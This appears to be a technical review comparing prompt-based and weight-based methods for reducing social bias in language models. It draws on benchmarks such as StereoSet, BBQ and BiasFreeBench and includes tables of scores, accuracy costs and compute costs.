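In 2021, Meade and colleagues applied five debiasing techniques to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two, counterfactual data augmentation and extra dropout, change the weights through further pretraining on Wikipedia. Two others, SentenceDebias and iterative nullspace projection, use projection and leave the weights unchanged. SentenceDebias estimates the gender direction from pairs of gender-swapped sentences. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to recognise gendered text, removes the information the classifier relied on, and repeats. The fifth, self-debiasing, lowers the probability of words that a biased prompt favours.

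The table shows StereoSet stereotype scores, for which 50 is ideal. The last column gives GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text after gender debiasing, where lower is better.

| Method | BERT, gender | BERT, race | BERT, religion | GPT-2, gender | GPT-2, race | GPT-2, religion | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.28 | 57.03 | 59.70 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 63.26 | 30.2 |
| Data augmentation | 59.61 | 56.73 | 58.37 | 64.02 | 57.31 | 63.55 | 35.3 |
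| Dropout | 60.66 | 57.07 | 59.13 | 63.35 | 57.50 | 64.17 | 37.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 57.25 | 57.29 | 60.31 | 60.17 | 58.96 | 63.95 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 57.78 | 58.73 | 56.05 | 56.43 | 59.62 | 65.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 59.34 | 54.30 | 57.26 | 60.84 | 57.33 | 60.45 | 31.9 |

Meade and colleagues ranked self-debiasing first. It was the only method that improved all six stereotype scores, though each by less than three points. It beat both weight-based methods on five of the six scores and practically tied with data augmentation on the other. SentenceDebias reduced GPT-2's bias more, but it doubled the model's perplexity.

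The ranking is based on two bias tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Self-debiasing leaves a model's internal vectors unchanged, so Meade and colleagues could not score it on SEAT, and they could not use it on the GLUE tasks either. It also made BERT worse at language modeling, raising a version of perplexity for masked models from 4.47 to 5.49, while data augmentation lowered it to 4.10.

Most of the methods made the models worse at predicting text. Meade and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell whether a better bias score reflects less bias or just a worse model. They also distrust small test sets. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, and on those SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24, well below the ideal of 50.

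### Eight methods on seven chat models

BiasFreeBench, the comparison by Xu and colleagues, scores what chat models write instead of the probabilities they assign. It includes four prompting methods:

- **Self-Awareness** adds a warning about a type of bias, such as age bias, to the end of the question.
- **Self-Reflection** is a version of the reprompting that Gallegos and colleagues used.
- **Self-Help** has the model rewrite the question to take out anything that might lead to a biased answer. The model then answers the rewritten version in a new session.
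- **Step-by-step reasoning** follows the reasoning prompt of Ganguli and colleagues.

The other four methods change the weights:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to produce anti-stereotyped replies.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** is a form of preference training, here on pairs of anti-stereotyped and stereotyped replies.
- **Safe RLHF** uses reinforcement learning with two scores, one for how helpful a reply is and one for how harmful.
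- **Task vector** editing first trains a deliberately biased copy of the model. It then subtracts the change that this training made: new weights = original weights − (biased weights − original weights).

The first test set has 15,678 ambiguous questions from BBQ. Xu and colleagues list only the two people as options and ask the model to choose one, so a model has to decline without being offered that option. GPT-4o mini classifies each reply as stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown", a category that includes refusals and answers such as "both". The second set, FairMT-Bench, has 10,195 five-turn conversations. Three automatic judges vote on whether the last reply is biased. On samples that people checked, the automatic labels matched the human labels every time for BBQ and 94% of the time for FairMT-Bench.

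The Bias-Free Score is the percentage of replies that are not stereotyped:

Bias-Free Score on BBQ = 100 × (anti-stereotyped + unknown) / all replies.

The table gives the scores on BBQ. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-4o mini because its weights are private, and Safe RLHF does not support the two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama and Qwen3.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek chat 7B | GPT-4o mini |
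|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.41 | 46.75 | 44.28 | 50.25 | 81.24 | 53.94 | 46.86 |
| Self-Awareness | 52.55 | 57.34 | 46.69 | 61.31 | 91.60 | 73.72 | 56.54 |
| Self-Reflection | 82.66 | 80.91 | 58.36 | 91.31 | 90.79 | 70.10 | 79.20 |
| Self-Help | 95.52 | 71.91 | 80.69 | 78.44 | 92.09 | 85.48 | 92.23 |
| Step-by-step | 82.82 | 96.11 | 87.24 | 91.98 | 92.63 | 61.94 | 92.48 |
| **Prompting average** | 78.39 | 76.57 | 68.25 | 80.76 | 91.78 | 72.81 | 80.11 |
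| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.11 | 43.84 | 44.40 | 40.27 | 81.17 | 46.32 | – |
| DPO | 58.56 | 53.54 | 43.41 | 45.90 | 85.86 | 60.77 | – |
| Task vector | 82.77 | 49.61 | 64.56 | 47.31 | 89.95 | 93.88 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 46.09 | – | 38.75 | – | 47.30 | 44.82 | – |
| **Training average** | 59.88 | 49.00 | 47.78 | 44.49 | 76.07 | 61.45 | – |

(Another table in the paper gives 41.17 for supervised fine-tuning on Mistral, but 81.17 fits the reported share of anti-stereotyped replies.)

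Prompting has a higher average than the task vector on every model tested with both, but its effect varies widely by prompt. On Llama-3.1, Self-Help raised the score by 43 points, while Self-Awareness did not improve it. The task vector did about as well on that model as Self-Reflection or step-by-step reasoning, and it beat every prompt on DeepSeek's chat model.

The task vector also reduced accuracy the most. DeepSeek's chat model lost 11.65 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and 15 points on COPA, which tests everyday cause and effect. Llama-3.1 fell from 94% to 60% on COPA, where guessing scores 50%. The other three training methods changed accuracy on these two tests by at most three points.

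Prompting also outperformed weight-based debiasing on FairMT-Bench. Step-by-step reasoning was the best method on all seven models, with scores between 94 and 99. Self-Awareness was usually second, although it had done little for several models on BBQ. Self-Help improved scores much less than it had on BBQ, because rewriting a long conversation is harder than rewriting a short question and sometimes changes its meaning.

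### Larger models and untrained kinds of bias

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison, without Safe RLHF, on five sizes of Qwen2.5. The average score rose steadily with model size under prompting but stayed roughly level under training. They suggest that prompting works better on larger models because those models have more knowledge and reasoning ability, whereas the benefit of training depends mainly on the data. Scores also varied more between prompts than between training methods, so a large model still needs a well-chosen prompt.

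To test whether training carries over to other kinds of bias, models were trained on one category of StereoSet at a time and tested on all nine categories of BBQ. DPO on gender examples alone did about as well as DPO on all four StereoSet categories, but supervised fine-tuning worked best with all four. Matching four-category DPO is a modest result, because it had raised Llama-3.1's score by only six points, and on Qwen2.5 almost all the trained versions did worse than the original.

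*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing a targeted bias can make untreated ones worse. A developer who retrains a model to treat men and women alike should therefore also test it for bias over religion, age and disability.

### How far the result favours prompting

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better. Citing earlier findings, they explain that models give more weight to the prompt's contents than to what they learned in training. A breakdown of Llama-3.1's replies suggests a simpler explanation. The figures are percentages, and the last column excludes replies that named nobody.

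| Method | Named nobody | Anti-stereotyped | Stereotyped | Stereotyped share of replies naming one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 27.8 | 47.6 | 63 |
| Self-Awareness | 22.1 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 61 |
| Self-Reflection | 66.2 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 51 |
| Self-Help | 93.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 65 |
| Step-by-step | 70.3 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 58 |
| DPO | 37.3 | 21.3 | 41.4 | 66 |
| Task vector | 72.4 | 10.4 | 17.2 | 62 |
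| Safe RLHF | 16.3 | 29.8 | 53.9 | 64 |

(The table omits supervised fine-tuning because the paper's figures for it conflict.)

The Bias-Free Score rose mainly because the model more often declined to choose. With Self-Help it declined 93% of the time, but when it did name someone, it followed the stereotype as often as before. Only Self-Reflection made the remaining choices roughly even. Declining is the right response to an ambiguous question, so the improvement is real. But the test can't show whether the model also declines when the question provides the answer, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral did with similar prompts. Xu and colleagues left out these disambiguated questions, arguing that clear facts distract a model from its stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues included them in their study to distinguish debiasing from over-refusal.

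The score is also a poor measure of balance. An unbiased model that picks one of the two people at random scores 50, about the same as most of the untreated models, while a model that always picks against the stereotype scores 100. GPT-4o mini scored 79.20 with Self-Reflection, but it gave 35.7% anti-stereotyped replies and 20.8% stereotyped ones, so it overcorrected.

Xu and colleagues also tried a second version of the score, in which an "unknown" reply counts half. Random choice and constant declining then both score 50, as they should if the aim is balance. Prompting still came closer to 50 on average for every model, so the choice of score doesn't explain the whole result. The lead was small on DeepSeek's chat model (47.4 against 46.5) and larger on Qwen2.5 (45.2 against 39.7).

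The training data are a more serious problem. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the task vector all used the same part of StereoSet, which had 8,497 examples after balancing. Only 319 of the original examples concern religion, and Xu and colleagues repeated them until they made up a quarter of the set. In each example, the preferred reply contradicts a stereotype, so none of them shows a model declining to answer, which is what scores well on BBQ. Safe RLHF used a general safety dataset of about 10,000 examples, a size the team chose to save computing time. The experiment shows that these prompts beat training on these data, but better data might have changed the ranking.

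The prompts had another advantage on BBQ because Xu and colleagues named the relevant type of bias in them, much as the persona method used BBQ's labels. This can't explain the results on FairMT-Bench, where the prompts mentioned only "social" bias and still performed much better.

Xu and colleagues measured general ability only for the four training methods, so their paper shows how the task vector affected general ability but not how the prompts did.

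### Comparisons with other winners

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, did measure this. They ranked one prompting method, the two-call self-debiasing of Gallegos and colleagues, against several methods that change the weights, using BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Two of the weight-based methods appear in the table as PEFT and LFTF. ReGiFT fine-tunes a model on written reasoning, and BiasEdit trains small networks to compute changes to a few of the model's weights.

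Their own method, KnowBias, uses questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" to find the neurons that contribute most to the right answer, then amplifies those neurons whenever the model runs. It changes neither the prompt nor the weights. In the table, a lower rank means less bias. The last column averages Llama-3.1's accuracy on four tests of science and common sense. PEFT and BiasEdit have a range there because each needs separate training for gender, race and religion.

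| Method | Bias rank, Llama-3.2-3B | Bias rank, Qwen3-4B | Bias rank, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 66.6 |
| Two-call prompt | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 55.0 |
| ReGiFT | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 59.0 |
| PEFT | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 42.2 to 64.8 |
| BiasEdit | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 50.0 to 64.6 |
| LFTF | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 66.5 |
| KnowBias | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 63.7 |

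The prompt beat all the weight-based methods on the smallest model, but none of the methods clearly stands out on the other two. The prompt also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by more than 11 points. A prompt can therefore damage general ability as much as retraining does, at least when the developer applies it to every question. But a developer can leave the prompt out of a chemistry question, while a change to the weights affects everything the model does.

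These ranks may be somewhat unreliable. A fifth of each rank comes from bias scores on disambiguated BBQ questions, where a model that answers correctly should score about zero. The untreated models scored between −0.69 and −0.95, which suggests a problem with the scoring or with how the models answered.

The results also depend on who runs the test. *BiasEdit* (2025), which introduced the editing method, reports stereotype scores between 46 and 57 with few losses of accuracy. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the version for gender lowered Llama-3.1's average accuracy by more than 16 points, though they may not have found its best settings.

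In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found that training clearly outperformed prompting. They asked six models loaded questions, such as whether farmers or politicians are more dishonest, and reworded each question in six ways. Some versions added a preamble, for instance saying that the question is hypothetical or that both groups are in identical circumstances. Others swapped the groups or reversed the attribute. Llama-3.2-3B refused to generalise about farmers and politicians when asked directly, but answered "Farmers" when the question included the preamble about identical circumstances.

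Fine-tuning on the original and reworded questions, mixed with ordinary ones to preserve general ability, raised the rate of safe responses from 54.7% to more than 88.9%. Putting examples in the prompt gave inconsistent results and sometimes made a model less likely to reject a biased question. This is surprising because Vedula and colleagues found in *ImplicitBBQ* that solved examples were the most dependable kind of prompt.

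The set-up here is almost the reverse of BiasFreeBench. Salimian and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of question and the same rewordings that they used in the test, which gave training an advantage. They also didn't try an instruction to reason about bias, which was the strongest prompt in BiasFreeBench. Together, the two studies suggest that training works well on the kinds of question it covers and that prompts do better where the training data don't match the use. Confirming this would require varying the data while holding everything else fixed, which neither study did.

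### Newer training methods

Work on changing the weights has continued, including for models of BERT's size, which can't follow written instructions. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, start from the observation that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error, so a model can improve by doing better on common kinds of sentence and worse on rare ones. Suppose 90% of the sentences have a loss of 1 and the other 10% a loss of 3, for an average of 1.2. A change that moves these losses to 0.8 and 3.2 lowers the average to 1.04, although the rare sentences are now worse off. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

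minimise over the weights θ: max over groups g of L(g, θ),

where L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g. It would reject the change in the example, because the worst loss rises from 3 to 3.2.

RobustDebias fine-tunes a masked language model on sentences that mention different groups of people, with the word for the group hidden. A second, small network sorts the sentences into clusters using the model's vectors and gives more weight to rarer types of bias. Training then focuses on the sentences in each cluster that the model predicts worst.

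On BERT, RobustDebias lowered the StereoSet stereotype score to 52.25, compared with 59.15 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. Its language modelling score was slightly higher, at 85.35 against 83.78. Gandhi and colleagues also compared it with four other weight-based methods, including Auto-Debias, which had a stereotype score of 53.16 but a language modelling score of only 63.71. They describe RobustDebias as best or second best for both gender and race on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs, but its CrowS-Pairs score for race, 56.67, is the furthest from 50 of the five methods.

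The method has the advantage of covering gender, race and religion with a single model, while several rivals need a separate model for each. Gandhi and colleagues' claim that it needs no hand-made word lists is only partly true, because the training sentences come from HolisticBias, a dataset that people built from 594 descriptive terms in 13 categories. Adding more categories also weakened the debiasing. When sentences about body type, age and ability outnumbered the rest, BERT's stereotype score rose from 52.25 to 56.46. The study shows progress in debiasing through training, but it includes no prompting method, so it doesn't settle how the two approaches compare.

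### Training and prompting together

A developer can combine prompt-based and weight-based debiasing. *Debias It Yourself* tests this combination with five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Each exercise has three steps. In one exercise, the model recognises that a statement such as "women are too emotional to be good leaders" contains a stereotype, thinks of a real person who defies it, and describes that person in some detail.

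The researchers taught these exercises in three ways. They put a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 such examples mixed with 100 ordinary ones, or had the model answer and then revise its answer by following the steps. They tested these methods separately and in combination on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with eleven other methods on five bias benchmarks.

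Most of the reduction in bias came from revision. Fine-tuning alone reduced bias only slightly and inconsistently. Fine-tuning followed by revision ranked first on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but on the two larger models revision alone ranked first and the combination second. This fits BiasFreeBench's finding that prompts work better on larger models. It also resembles the older result on BERT in which Co2PT's soft prompt worked no better on a model already debiased with Auto-Debias than it did alone.

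The best methods kept their accuracy on three reasoning tests, while some rivals reached similarly low bias but lost much of their reasoning accuracy. In a separate experiment that used examples about gender only, bias on other dimensions also fell, by up to 14.8%. The choice among the five exercises made little difference. Reviewing the answer may therefore matter more than the psychology behind the exercise, as it may have in the experiments of Furniturewala and colleagues.

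The reasoning tests cover school science and everyday cause and effect, so they wouldn't show whether a model avoids justified conclusions about people. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models now process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. Like KnowBias, the method came first in a comparison that its inventors ran, and the two teams share members.

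### Access, cost and control

When the evidence on bias is this close for prompt-based and weight-based debiasing, the choice between them may depend on practical differences. The GPU figures below come from Xu and colleagues' experiments on models with seven or eight billion weights.

| Method | Access required | Computation once | Extra computation per query | How to reverse it | Who can remove it |
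|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Text input | Almost none beyond testing | A few more input tokens | Delete the sentence | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Reasoning step or several calls | Text input | Almost none beyond testing | Longer output or repeated calls | Drop the extra step | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Self-debiasing by word probabilities | Probabilities of possible next words | None | One more run of the model per description | Switch it off | Whoever runs the model |
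| Soft prompt | Weights for training, vector input in use | Training of a small set of vectors | A slightly longer input | Remove the vectors | Whoever runs the model |
| Supervised fine-tuning or DPO with LoRA | Weights | Training on two 48 GB GPUs | None once merged into the weights | Remove the added matrices | Whoever holds the weights |
| Task vector | Weights | Training on eight 80 GB GPUs | None | Restore the saved original | Whoever holds the weights |

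Prompts vary widely in how many tokens they use. On BBQ, Xu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1 used about 77 tokens per question with Self-Awareness, 101 with Self-Reflection, 141 with step-by-step reasoning and 440 with Self-Help. At a million questions a day, Self-Help would process 363 million more tokens daily than Self-Awareness, which is a one-line warning. Training adds no compute per question, so it takes less compute relative to prompting as use grows. Some edits also take little compute to make, and *BiasEdit* reports using a single GPU for models of this size.

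A prompt is easier to correct than a set of weights. If an instruction turns out to favour one group, the developer can change it within minutes and for one application only. Being easy to change also makes a prompt a weaker safeguard. A customer who builds on a company's model usually writes the prompt and can leave the instruction out. Users of the finished product can't delete the instruction, but they can add text that contradicts it. In Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, LoRA training was much more robust than a fairness instruction, though the training had included BBQ questions.

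Users can undo weight-based debiasing if they can change the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues, even ordinary fine-tuning on a new task brought back some of BERT's bias.
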